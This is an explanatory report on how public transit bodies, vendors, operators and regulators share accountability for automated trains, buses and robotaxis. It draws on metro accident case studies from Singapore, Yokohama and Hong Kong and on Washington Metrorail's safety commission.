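# Public fleet operators and accountability for the safety of autonomous systems

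## The parties to a public automated fleet and what accountability means

Transit authorities and other public bodies run, or let others run, trains, buses, shuttles and taxis that software drives with little or no help from a person on board. Driverless metros have been in service for decades, automated buses have mostly run as pilots, and robotaxis carry passengers in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Austin. A public fleet operator is a public body, or a company it owns, that runs such vehicles for the public or has a contractor run them in its name. Public operators seldom build the automated system. A private vendor supplies it, and other companies may make the vehicle and run the service. After a crash, the records, the expertise to read them and the means of stopping the other vehicles can therefore belong to different organisations, none of them the public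 operator.

### The parties on one bus line

For example, on a city line where automated buses run between a railway station and a hospital, the transit authority plans the route and pays for the service. A bus company operates the service, which includes charging the buses, staffing the control room and dealing with passengers who leave bags on board. A vendor supplies and updates the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the bus without continuous human control. A vehicle maker builds the bus. A regulator approves the vehicle, licenses the service, or both. After a crash, an accident investigator works out why it happened, usually to prevent another one and not to assign blame. An insurer pays the injured and may then try to recover the money from the company at fault.

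Real projects merge some of these roles and split others. The Federal Transit Administration's *Considerations for Partnering on Emerging Public Transportation Technology Projects* draws on published evaluations and five interviews about American pilot projects between 2018 and 2022. Many of those projects had one vendor for the technology and another for operations, which slowed communication because the transit agency's questions went through the operator to the technology company and the answers came back the same way. A technology company that runs the service itself avoids this delay, but it may have no procedure for routine matters such as forgotten bags. The paper also describes a conflict of interest, since the agency wants to find the system's limits and the vendor has reason to play them down. For example, marketing material might list a top speed of 25 mph for a shuttle that reaches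 only 10 or 11 mph in service. Some vendors went out of business or dropped out partway through. Five interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

The regulator's role is no simpler. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District of Columbia's transport department, describes how the United States has traditionally divided responsibility. The federal government regulates how vehicles are built, states regulate licensing, and states and cities handle operations, enforcement, data and liability. An ADS is both a piece of equipment and the driver, so it falls under both federal vehicle regulation and state licensing, and the study warns of gaps in oversight.

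European law divides responsibility differently. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of the driving system and leaves member states free to regulate how the vehicles operate in local transport. It uses a separate term, "transport service operator", for whoever provides the service. The manufacturer that applied for approval remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life. The bus company's duties depend mostly on national law and its contract.

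### Levels, grades, operating conditions and logs

Engineers classify automated road vehicles using the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which run from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automated driving everywhere, in all conditions). At Level 2 the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver supervises and is responsible at all times. At Level 4 the system drives itself within set conditions and needs no human to take over. Most commercial driverless services are at Level 4, according to Buckley and colleagues. A bus that its vendor designed for Level 4 may still spend months in service at Level 2, with a driver who can be identified as the responsible person if it hits something.

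Railways have their own scale, the Grades of Automation (GoA). At GoA 1 a driver controls the train. At GoA 2 the train drives itself between stations while a driver stays in the cab, usually to work the doors and handle emergencies. At GoA 3 an attendant elsewhere on the train replaces the driver, and GoA 4 requires no staff on board. These grades cannot be converted into the levels used for road vehicles, because a GoA 4 train usually runs on a closed track, while a Level 4 bus shares the street with cyclists.

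Operating conditions are the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which an automated system is approved to run. Under the European Commission's regulation, the manufacturer sets these conditions, and the system must recognise features such as rain, snow, fog, darkness, lane markings and the type of road. When the bus reaches the limits of its operating conditions, it must bring itself to a safe stop and warn any operator on board or in the control room. A transit authority that wants to extend the line into the evening, outside the approved hours, therefore needs the manufacturer to extend the conditions first.

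The vehicle log is the time-stamped record of what the system sensed, decided and did. The original 2022 text of the European regulation, which the Commission has since amended, requires the system to record these events: switching on and off, requests to and commands from a remote operator, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures, safe stops and some lane changes. Each entry includes the reason where appropriate, the date, the position, the time to within a second and the software version. The text recommends storage for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use, after which new entries overwrite the oldest. The list does not include camera images or other raw sensor data, so an investigator could learn from the required entries that a bus began an emergency manoeuvre at 14:32:07 but not whether it had detected a pedestrian.

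Having a log does not guarantee being able to use it. Owning the data means having the right to decide who uses it, while access means being able to read it when needed, which is possible without ownership. The European regulation requires the manufacturer to explain how to read the data but leaves the terms of access to other Union or national law. The UN's vehicle-standards forum put similar duties on manufacturers when it adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. According to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require a data recorder in the vehicle and continuous monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer. UN News expected them to enter into force in about a month, whereas The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. Neither report mentions a right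 for a transit authority to read the recorder, so an authority that wants one has to rely on national law or put it in the contract. The Federal Transit Administration found that data was often disputed in the American pilots, and recommended that the call for bids specify the data, its format and its frequency.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition suits the subject better than common usage, in which the word can mean anything from openness to good behaviour.

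Much of what is called accountability does not meet that definition. A transit authority that publishes its crash figures is transparent, but it is accountable only if some particular body can question it about them. Consultation before a launch is not accountability, because accountability concerns what somebody has already done. The power to give orders is not enough either, because control can be exercised in advance without anyone having to explain anything. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation or a forum's veto over the actor's next decision. A body other than the forum can also impose them. Bovens gives the example of an ombudsman, who exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act. An accident investigator who can recommend changes but not order them is in much the same position.

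On the bus line, the vendor explains itself to the bus company, the bus company to the transit authority, and the authority to the city council. The bus company and the authority are therefore each a forum for one party and an actor before another. This chain depends on the information passed along it. A 2015 definition by the scholar Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, begins with establishing facts and assigning causality, before any judgement or sanction. If only the vendor can read the log, everyone further up the chain has to rely on the vendor's account of its own product.

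Bovens also discusses the "problem of many hands", which is that outsiders struggle to find out who in an organisation contributed what. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account. That works less well for an automated bus, because the people involved work for several companies, and someone must first decide which company is the actor.

Accountability is also distinct from legal liability and from causing the harm. Suppose the bus brakes hard for a plastic bag and a standing passenger breaks a wrist. The vendor's software caused the injury, but the bus company's insurer may still have to pay if the law or the contract puts that cost on whoever runs the bus. The transit authority may owe nothing and still have to tell the council why it kept the buses running after an earlier report of the same fault. Liability and accountability overlap, since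 Bovens counts courts among the forums, but an insurer can settle a claim without anyone giving an explanation.

### The moral crumple zone

The people the public blames are often not those who had control or are legally liable. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that after an accident with a complex automated system, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

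One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot with little practice in hand-flying raised the nose when the correct response was to lower it. The official report listed poor system feedback and insufficient training alongside the crew's mistakes, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots. Elish does not call the pilots blameless, but argues that years of watching an autopilot had left them badly prepared to take over when it disconnected.

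In the other case closest to public fleets, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own safety features, including automatic braking, when it was running. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

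Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The blame went to the manufacturer. The machine showed technicians an error indicating that it had not delivered the dose, so they could learn otherwise only from patients' reports of pain. Months of inquiry had assigned fault before the press took up the story. Elish concludes from the contrast that moral crumple zones are likely to form straight after a highly publicised accident, and that they depend on what the operator could see and do. A handful of well-known accidents, picked because they illustrate the idea, cannot show how often moral crumple zones form. The article covers public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, although Elish expects those perceptions to influence liability through press coverage and official reports.

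On a public fleet, the people most at risk of becoming moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, are the attendant on a Level 2 bus and the controller watching the screens. Applying the term to the public body itself stretches it from a person to an organisation, but it would fit an authority whose name is on the bus and which cannot read the log, correct the software or stop the fleet. It fits much less well if the authority could have demanded those powers in the contract and did not, because it had control when the terms were being set. A public operator can also create a moral crumple zone by blaming the attendant.

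### Four arrangements

A public body's control over a fleet depends largely on how it came to be involved. In the simplest arrangement it runs the system itself, as the city-owned Osaka Metro did with its automated buses at Expo 2025. Its staff watch the vehicles and can take them off the road, but they still rely on a vendor to explain why the software behaved as it did.

In a contracted service, such as Jacksonville's automated shuttle, a contractor runs the vehicles in the public authority's name, so passengers see a public service. The contractor's staff are the first to learn of an incident, and what the authority hears from them, and how soon, depends on the contract.

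Sometimes a public body only licenses or hosts a private fleet. Robotaxis operate in San Francisco, for example, under permits from California state agencies. The company owns the vehicles, the data and the control room. A licensing agency can attach conditions to the permit or revoke it, but a city that only hosts the fleet may have to rely on persuasion.

The last arrangement involves no vehicles. An agency buys an AI tool for its own decisions or for surveillance, such as ranking benefit claims for investigation or matching faces on camera footage. An incident here is a wrong decision about a person, who may never find out that software played a part. The agency can usually stop using the tool whenever it likes, but noticing that it should stop is harder.

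### Ways to stop a fleet

The power to halt is the legal or contractual right and the practical means to stop one vehicle, a route or a whole fleet. A party may have only one of these. For example, a transit authority's contract may let it suspend the service even though its control room has no link to the vehicles.

| Kind of halt | What it stops | Who can usually order it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
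| On-board stop | One vehicle | The system, a passenger or an attendant | Falls inside the bus, a crash from behind, a blocked lane |
| Remote stop | One vehicle or several | The control room | Needs a working connection and an alert controller |
| Route or fleet withdrawal | A line, or every vehicle | The operator, the authority if its contract allows, sometimes the vendor | Passengers lose their service |
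| Permit suspension or restriction | A company's permission to operate, or part of it such as one type of road | The regulator | Comes after the harm, and may rest on the company's own reports |
| Contract termination | The vendor's or contractor's role | The authority | Slow, and may end access to staff and records |

Under the European Commission's regulation, passengers must have a way to request a stop. An attendant or a remote operator may also request one, but the system carries it out, choosing the safest available place and aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared unless there is a severe failure. A safety stop may therefore be much harder than ordinary braking with standing passengers, which the regulation limits to 2.4 metres per second squared where traffic rules do not specify otherwise. The bus may set off again only after the system's own checks, or an operator,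 confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. If it has stopped in an unsuitable place, an operator can have it move to a better one at up to 6 km/h.

Stopping creates danger for others as well. Google's test cars were rear-ended surprisingly often between 2015 and 2017, and Elish suggests, without claiming proof, that they may have driven more cautiously than the drivers behind them expected. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators who misread their instruments shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, which made the accident much worse. Withdrawing a whole fleet is harmful in a less visible way, because some of the people left at the stop will travel by less safe means.

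### Four questions for any case

The same four questions apply to a metro, a bus line, a robotaxi permit and a purchased AI tool:

1. Who monitors incidents? This may be the vendor, a contractor, the public body's own control room, or nobody until a passenger complains.
2. Who owns the data, and who can read it? The answer decides whether a forum can check the explanation it receives.
3. Who can halt operation, by which of the means in the table, and how quickly?
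4. Who pays? Besides compensation for the injured, the bill includes repairs, replacement buses and the money already spent on a system that no longer runs.

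## Control-system failures on metros in Singapore and Yokohama

In three metro accidents between 2017 and 2019, in Singapore, Yokohama and Hong Kong, the control system worked from wrong or missing data and the staff on duty could not tell. These accidents happened even though metros ought to be the easiest public fleets to hold to account, since the track is closed, control-room staff monitor every train, and the equipment logs its operations. A supplier's software was at fault in Singapore and Hong Kong. The Yokohama fault arose from a mismatch between several companies' products, because each company had assumed something different about the others' equipment.

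### How train control keeps trains apart

Automatic train control has two main parts. Automatic train protection keeps trains apart and brakes any train that goes too fast. Automatic train operation starts the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. If train protection has a fault, the only safeguard left is for someone on board or in the control room to intervene in time.

Older signalling divides the line into fixed blocks and keeps a train out of any block that another train occupies. Newer metros use communications-based train control (CBTC), described in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) by the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), Hong Kong's railway safety regulator. Each train reports its position and speed by radio to a zone controller, a computer responsible for one stretch of line. The zone controller calculates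 a safe distance and sends each train a limit beyond which it may not run. Because the protected space moves with the train, trains can run closer together and the line can carry more people. The drawback is that safety depends on the computer's data about each train, including its length.

### Who owns, runs, supplies and regulates

The asset owner usually pays for the track, trains and signalling, the operator runs the service and reports incidents, and the supplier designs the signalling and has to show that it is safe. A safety authority approves the result and can penalise failures. One organisation often holds two or three of these roles.

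| Role | Singapore, East-West Line | Yokohama Seaside Line | Hong Kong, Tsuen Wan Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or buyer of the control system | Land Transport Authority | Yokohama Seaside Line company | MTR Corporation |
| Operator | SMRT | The same company | MTR Corporation |
| Supplier | Thales | A vehicle maker and several equipment makers | Joint venture of Alstom and Thales |
| Safety authority | Land Transport Authority | National transport ministry | EMSD |

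In Singapore, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), a government body, both owns the rail assets and penalises the operator, so after an accident it may have to judge a project of its own. Washington's Metrorail, by contrast, answers to a separate safety commission. In Yokohama, the city holds 63.37% of the shares in the operating company, according to the City of Yokohama's *金沢シーサイドラインの列車事故について【報告】* (2019), a paper that the city's roads bureau presented to a council committee a month after the accident.

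### Joo Koon, November 2017

In November 2017 Singapore's East-West Line had two signalling systems. Thales's new CBTC controlled the Tuas West Extension at the western end, and the old system controlled the rest. Every westbound train switched from the old system to the new one at Pioneer, the station before Joo Koon, according to the enthusiast site Land Transport Guru.

On the morning of 15 November a six-car train left its depot with a software protection feature that officials called a "bubble", because it acts as an invisible barrier around the train. The train passed a signalling circuit that Torque reported was incompatible with the CBTC, and the software removed the bubble. Without it, the train appeared in the new system as a three-car train, according to the LTA's deputy chief executive, Chua Chong Kheng (Malay Mail, 2017). In effect the software treated the track under the rear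 three cars as empty.

At about 8.18 a.m. the train stopped at Joo Koon to let its passengers off because of what the LTA called "an anomaly in the train signalling system", in a statement carried by Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*. A second train, running in automatic mode with a driver (a "train captain") on board, came up behind. It should have stopped 10.7 metres short of the first, according to the New Straits Times' *Technical glitch caused collision of SMRT trains* (2017). Astro Awani's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017) reported that at 8.20, when the first train had closed its doors and was about to leave, the second moved forward under the control of the signalling system and hit it.

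Press reports on the day put the number of injured at 28. The Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) gives the official figure as 37, including four SMRT staff. Most left hospital the same day and all within a week. Ten needed further outpatient treatment.

### What SMRT, the LTA and Thales knew

The Ministry of Transport's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018) answers a member of parliament who asked whether the control room had known that the bubble had failed, and whether the second driver could have stopped. Khaw said that neither the control room staff nor the drivers knew that the software could remove the bubble. If they had, the driver of the second train could have switched to manual or held the train with the emergency stop button. According to the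 train's logs, the driver did not manage to apply the emergency brakes in time. Thales had not anticipated the failure either. It required several conditions to occur in a particular order, and Khaw called it an isolated case with no precedent, "even for Thales".

Elish expected blame to fall on the nearest human operator in the first days after a publicised accident, but this did not happen at Joo Koon. On the day of the collision, Chua placed responsibility for signalling safety primarily with Thales, and the minister later made a point of explaining why the driver could not have known. This may be partly because investigators had found the software fault within hours, leaving no time for speculation that the driver had been careless.

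The investigation was quick but not fully independent. Thales, the LTA and SMRT carried it out together at first, and the LTA published the final summary in December 2017. The ministry traced the failure to "complications" from running two signalling systems simultaneously on one line. The LTA had coordinated the rollout that included this arrangement, but the public findings focused on software logic.

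SMRT could hardly have found the fault in advance without Thales. Its staff had no way to test the sequence of failures, and they could not look for a failure that the software's designers had not imagined. But they knew something was wrong with the first train's signalling, because that was why they were emptying it. A standing rule that the train behind must switch to manual whenever a train stops for an unexplained signalling fault would have prevented the collision, and SMRT could have written it without access to the software. The rule would cause extra delay each time a harmless fault appeared.

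### Who changed the line, and who paid

The government then decided to run the Tuas West Extension separately from the rest of the line, so that no train had to cross between the two signalling systems. According to Land Transport Guru, this lasted from 19 November 2017 until the new signalling covered the whole line in May 2018. In the meantime, westbound passengers got off at Joo Koon, took a free shuttle bus to Gul Circle and boarded another train. Thales modified the track circuit and corrected the software.

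Of the measures taken, a simulator did most to reduce dependence on the supplier. The LTA invited Thales to build a CBTC test laboratory in Singapore, where the LTA and SMRT could try out software and hardware before putting it on the railway. By May 2019, it was Thales's largest such laboratory, according to the ministry's *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2019). It lets the owner and operator test for failures that they think of themselves, although the equipment and the underlying code remain the supplier's.

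In February 2018, the *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* stated that SMRT, "as the rail operator", had reimbursed passengers' medical and related expenses and would continue to do so. Passengers therefore had one company to deal with and did not have to prove whose software had failed. That company was not the one at fault, however, as the Land Transport Authority (LTA) stated in *Financial Penalties Imposed on SMRT for Two Rail Incidents* that the collision "was not due to actions by SMRT". The penalties of S$1.9 million were for a 2016 accident that killed two trainees and a 2017 tunnel flood that SMRT could have prevented by maintaining its pumps. The LTA's main means of enforcement was the operating licence, which binds the operator but not the signalling supplier.

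### Yokohama, June 2019

The Yokohama Seaside Line is a 10.8-kilometre elevated line whose rubber-tyred trains have run without staff on board (GoA 4) since 1994. At 20.15 on 1 June 2019 a train due to leave the Shin-Sugita terminus set off the wrong way and hit the buffer at the end of the track. The fullest account is the Japan Transport Safety Board's railway accident investigation report, *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2021).

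Two wires, F and R, ran the length of the train and carried the direction command to the motor controllers. Voltage on F meant away from Shin-Sugita, and voltage on R meant towards it. If neither wire carried voltage, the controllers kept the direction they had last used.

The F wire had rested against the sharp edge of a steel sill in the first car, probably since the train was built in 2013. Over about 520,000 kilometres, vibration wore through its insulation. On a run that left Shin-Sugita at 19.15, the wire shorted against the steel and melted. The train carried on because the controllers kept their direction, and it returned using the R wire, which was intact. To leave Shin-Sugita again, it needed the F wire. Because that wire no longer worked, the controllers kept the previous direction and drove the train towards the buffer.

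Several safeguards should have caught the error. The station equipment checked that the train had changed direction, but it read a different pair of wires, the ones that select the leading cab, and these worked normally. The train could detect backward movement only when a direction signal was present. The speed protection relied on an antenna in the first car, which was now at the rear and did not reach the protected stretch of track until after the impact. The short circuit lasted about 0.27 seconds, too briefly to trip a 15-amp breaker that also served the motor controllers. The board calculated that a separate 5-amp breaker for the direction wires would probably have tripped and stopped the train.

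The train reached 25 km/h in eight seconds, but the buffer was designed for 10 km/h. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were injured, 12 of them seriously, which in Japanese statistics means at least 30 days of treatment. Early counts of the injured were lower, at 14 from the transport ministry and 15 from the city.

Three controllers were on duty, two of them watching the trains and stations. They received no warning before the train moved. An emergency-brake message appeared on their screens at almost the same moment as a passenger reported over the intercom that the train had gone the wrong way and people had been hurt. The brake had come on only because the impact jolted a door open. The controllers checked the platform camera and halted every train on the line.

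### Who was responsible for the design

The board found that the companies had never settled who was responsible for making the parts work safely together. The operator believed its contract made the vehicle maker responsible for designing the whole train, including the equipment. The vehicle maker thought that it designed the body and connections, and that each equipment maker was responsible for the safety of its own device. The operator and the vehicle maker each believed that the other had been running the design meetings. There were 32 of these meetings and another 31 with the equipment makers, and no one at any of them considered what would happen if a direction wire broke.

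The fault came from combining two designs that were each safe on their own. The line's older trains also sent power and direction commands along separate wires, but their controllers did not store a direction, so a broken wire would have left them standing still. On ordinary railways, controllers may store the direction, but a train without a direction command usually gets no power command either. The new train combined the older trains' circuit with a standard railway controller. The controller's maker assumed that the circuit would block the power command when there was no direction command, while the vehicle maker assumed that the controller used its stored direction only for braking.

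Trade secrets made the misunderstanding harder to clear up. The vehicle maker told the board that suppliers of highly specialised equipment did not disclose some of its workings, and that the undisclosed part was growing as trains became more electronic. But the motor controller's functional specification did disclose the decisive fact, that the controller would keep its previous direction if both wires were dead. The specification did not cover what would happen if a power command arrived in that state, and nobody at the meetings worked it out.

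The operator therefore had a better chance than SMRT, in principle, of finding its fault without the supplier. An engineer with the specification could have found the danger by asking what would happen if each wire broke. But the company told the board that it had asked the vehicle maker to lead because it had few staff and no experience of designing vehicles. The train had passed its monthly inspection on 21 May and a shorter one on 30 May. The board judged that such inspections could hardly have revealed the worn wire, since testing wires one by one means disconnecting many joints and risks causing new faults.

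After the accident, the company did most of the work of finding the cause itself. It described the steps in a report of 14 June 2019 to the transport ministry (MLIT) review on preventing accidents on driverless lines, published with the review's papers (*無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会*, 2019). Staff downloaded the data from the train's recorder, which showed no voltage on either direction wire. They then measured the wires in all five cars and traced the fault to the first car, where the F wire came away broken when they pulled it. They also rechecked the controller's software conditions and found that it kept the last direction. The recorder had logged the loss of voltage at least half an hour before the crash. The company could read that data, but neither its staff nor its equipment was checking it while the train ran.

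### Reopening and the review of driverless lines

The line reopened on 4 June with drivers operating the trains manually and the automatic speed protection still working, after overnight tests that ministry officials attended. Before driverless running could resume, the company changed the software so that the motors would run only with voltage on one of the direction wires (F and R), and so that the emergency brake would come on if the wheels turned without that voltage. It also rewired the station check to read these wires directly, and inspected the wiring on its whole fleet. Ministry officials attended further tests on two nights in late August.

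Osaka was more cautious after an accident on its driverless Nanko Port Town line in October 1993. According to MLIT's list of operators, the line ran with attendants on board until February 2000.

On 3 June the ministry also told the other six operators of automated lines of this kind to watch trains closely at the stations where they reverse. It brought all seven companies together on 6 June and set up a review a week later under Takafumi Koseki, a professor at the University of Tokyo. The review compared what each company's trains would do if both direction wires were dead. On the other six systems the train would not move, and if it did roll backwards, the system would still detect this and stop it. By July 2019 the review had also accepted Yokohama's corrections as effective. A comparison like this can show only that the other lines are free of the fault that has already happened. The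 ministry acknowledged this limit by asking the companies to analyse the possible causes of brake failure as well.

### A signalling test in Hong Kong

MTR Corporation, Hong Kong's rail operator, hired a joint venture of Alstom and Thales in 2015 to replace the signalling on seven lines. At 2.44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, MTR was rehearsing a computer failure on the Tsuen Wan Line, with 34 trains and no passengers, when two of the trains collided at a crossover near Central station. Both drivers went to hospital for checks and left the same day.

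Signalling of this kind usually has two zone controllers, one in charge and a synchronised backup. MTR had asked for a third, to keep trains running if both failed. The third did not copy everything from the others, so that one bad piece of data could not disable all three, and it had to rebuild some of the data when it took over. A programming error introduced in July 2017 stopped it from rebuilding the data on places where routes conflict. When the third controller took over that night, its data did not mark the crossover as one of those places, so it let both trains in. One driver pressed the emergency stop too late.

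MTR's own panel attributed the accident to three errors that its contractor, Thales, had made in changing the software, according to Tsang's *MTR Corp blames Thales for crash*. EMSD, the regulator, agreed about the cause but pointed out that the panel had left out the role of MTR's own project team. It advised MTR to avoid "over-reliance on the contractor", according to the Hong Kong government's *EMSD announces investigation results on incident of new signalling system testing*.

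MTR had more warning than either SMRT or the Yokohama company. An independent safety assessor it had hired reported in October 2018 that weaknesses in the system's safety assurance could lead to an accident. In February and March 2019 the assessor added that it was not convinced the system met international standards. MTR postponed the start of passenger service by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's terms covered safety in passenger service, not readiness for tests. EMSD's consultants found that people had mistaken a slide presentation for permission to hold the drills. They also found that MTR had not worked closely with the regulator or shared the assessor's latest findings with it. Roderick Smith, one of EMSD's outside experts, noted in MTR's favour that nobody had clearly advised it to stop testing.

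After the crash, EMSD reproduced the collision on simulators in the contractor's offices in Hong Kong and Toronto, and on MTR's training platform at Ho Man Tin station. In principle, the error could therefore have been found beforehand without moving a train. But EMSD knew exactly what to reproduce, which made its search far easier. Before the crash, someone would have had to think of that exact combination, with both main controllers down and two trains heading for the same crossover, and the contractor had not fully simulated it. EMSD's consultants doubted that even the independent software audit, which was running late, would have found the error.

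MTR suspended the tests, and the government ruled that they could resume only once EMSD was satisfied that the system was safe. The original opening target was May 2018. By November 2022, MTR expected the line's new signalling in 2025 at the earliest, according to RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system may come in 2025* (2022).

MTR also depended on a supplier, Siemens, for the signalling on its East Rail Line. An investigation panel found that Siemens should have provided a full investigation of a known software problem and that MTR should have asked for one, according to the International Railway Journal's *Hong Kong East Rail Line signalling upgrade to launch following review*. This time officials took part in the technical work alongside the two companies. According to a Hong Kong government statement, government departments examined the data logs and software code and helped simulate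 the fault.

### Changes in Japan's and Singapore's rules

The Japan Transport Safety Board, which can make recommendations but cannot issue orders, recommended in 2021 that the transport minister have operators and manufacturers follow a set procedure whenever they design or alter a driverless train system. Before design begins, the companies agree who is responsible for what, including who makes the whole system work together, and then identify the hazards systematically. After design, they check the result against that list of hazards. In a separate opinion, the board asked the transport ministry (MLIT) to consider making these steps formal requirements. MLIT's *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021), the papers of the review's fourth meeting, set out a plan to question vehicle makers about how Yokohama's division of responsibility had differed from other lines', and then to consider what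 future driverless systems would need. As of March 2021, the ministry had not yet made the steps a requirement.

The main change in Singapore is in who investigates. After Joo Koon, the LTA investigated with the operator and the supplier. By September 2024, when an axle-box failure on an SMRT train disrupted the East-West Line for six days, a separate Transport Safety Investigation Bureau was examining rail accidents solely to prevent future ones, as the Ministry of Transport's *Actions Against Senior Management and Technical Personnel for Lapses* explains. The LTA kept the power to punish, fining SMRT S$2.4 million for breaching its licence and directing it to invest at least S$600,000 in improvements.

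The Land Transport Authority (LTA) ran its own inquiry into the 2024 failure, but with an outside expert panel and a forensic analysis by the testing company SGS, according to its *LTA Completes Investigation into the Cause of East-West Line Service Disruption*. The damage was too severe for the inquiry to establish a definitive cause. SMRT bore the cost of the replacement buses, lost fares and repairs. The transport minister had announced before the investigation finished that SMRT would do so regardless of the outcome, Mothership (2024) reported.

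The 2024 accident had a mechanical cause, but it raised a question about oversight that applies equally to software. SMRT had lengthened the interval between overhauls of the train without a detailed engineering risk assessment. In September 2025 a member of parliament asked why SMRT had been able to extend the interval by 38% without the LTA's approval (see the ministry's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Regulatory Oversight*, 2025). A regulator that learns of such a decision only after a train has failed can penalise the operator but can no longer prevent the failure.

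## Washington's Metrorail and a commission that can take trains out of service

After the Joo Koon collision, Singapore's Land Transport Authority helped to investigate a signalling project that it had coordinated. Washington gives these roles to separate bodies. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), a public body, owns and runs Metrorail, a metro with 98 stations in the District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission inspects the railway and can order trains out of service. In October 2021 the commission took more than half the fleet out of service. Three years later it had to decide whether WMATA could let its trains drive themselves again, which they had not done since a fatal collision in 2009.

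### The 2009 collision

When Metrorail opened in 1976, its trains could run automatically at GoA 2, with an operator in the cab. In 2009, one train hit another from behind near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the operator of the rear train. WMATA then switched off automatic train operation.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the control system had stopped detecting a train, according to Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines*. The fault was therefore in train protection, not train operation. Investigators later cleared automatic operation, but it stayed off because WMATA was dealing with other safety problems, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns*. Manual driving could not fix the detection equipment, and it had its own risk. Trains passed red signals 14 times in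 2024, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Annual Report on WMSC Operations and the Safety of the WMATA Rail* (2026).

### What the commission can see

In 2009 the Tri-State Oversight Committee, a joint effort of three transport departments, oversaw Metrorail without the enforcement powers that the commission now has. In 2012 Congress required states to have legally and financially independent oversight agencies for rail transit, and in 2015 the Federal Transit Administration took over the committee's work. The District, Maryland and Virginia then passed identical laws creating the commission, and Congress approved this interstate compact in August 2017. Each of the three governments appoints two commissioners and an alternate. The governments and federal grants fund the commission's budget of about $7.5 million a year.

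The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Program Standard* (2025) contains the rules WMATA must follow. Inspectors may arrive unannounced, interview staff and contractors, and review video and radio recordings. Their WMATA laptops give them access to most of the agency's internal systems. In the first hours and days after an accident, WMATA must hand over raw data as it collects it.

WMATA must report safety events to the commission within two hours. It must call and email about a death, a derailment, a collision between trains, a runaway train or an evacuation for safety reasons, and it must also notify the Federal Transit Administration. For lesser events, such as passing a red signal, exceeding a speed limit or overshooting a station, an email to the commission is enough.

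This system still relies on WMATA to notice an event and report it. In July 2024, during routine monitoring of radio traffic, the commission's staff told WMATA that a train might have passed a red signal near Brentwood. WMATA's control centre learned of it about 20 minutes later. In March 2025, an operator on the Red Line near Union Station left automatic mode without permission and moved the train without speed commands. WMATA missed the deadline for reporting it, according to an investigation report by the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2026).

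A regulator with a legal right to records does not always get them. In February 2024 the commission asked for documents for an audit of whether WMATA's staff were fit for duty. WMATA refused most of the request, and the commission issued a subpoena in April and went to court in October. A magistrate judge sided with the commission in December 2025, but WMATA objected and obtained a stay, so two years after the request the audit had barely started. The dispute concerns health and drug-testing programmes, not train data, but it shows how long an operator can withhold records.

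### The order of 17 October 2021

The commission's chief executive can order a vehicle, or a class of vehicles, out of service without a vote. The commissioners can suspend rail service on a line only by a unanimous vote of those present. Both powers are for urgent risks that WMATA cannot or will not deal with. WMATA can ask for reconsideration, first from the chief executive and then from the commissioners, but it needs the commission's written approval to return vehicles to service or reopen a line.

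A Blue Line train derailed between Rosslyn and Arlington Cemetery on 12 October 2021. The wheels on one axle had moved outward. WMATA started checking its other 7000-series cars three days later and found more with similar defects. On 17 October the commission's chief executive, David Mayer, ordered WMATA to take every 7000-series car out of passenger service by 5 a.m. the next day. These cars made up about 60% of the fleet, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA's 7000-series fleet pulled again from service* (2021).

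According to its order, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2021) took cars that had not yet failed an inspection out of service because nobody knew how many had the defect or how often to inspect them to catch it before an accident. The order required WMATA to find the cause, devise a way to detect the defect and write a plan for safely returning each car to service, all under the commission's oversight, but it did not prescribe a repair.

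WMATA could have reported these wheel defects much earlier. Minutes of the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2021) from 26 October record that WMATA had been finding them in routine inspections since 2017. There were between two and five failures a year until 2020, and 18 in 2021 before the derailment, but WMATA told the commission about them only after it. The two-hour rule mostly covers things that happen to trains and people, and a wheel that fails a measurement in a workshop can easily pass as ordinary maintenance.

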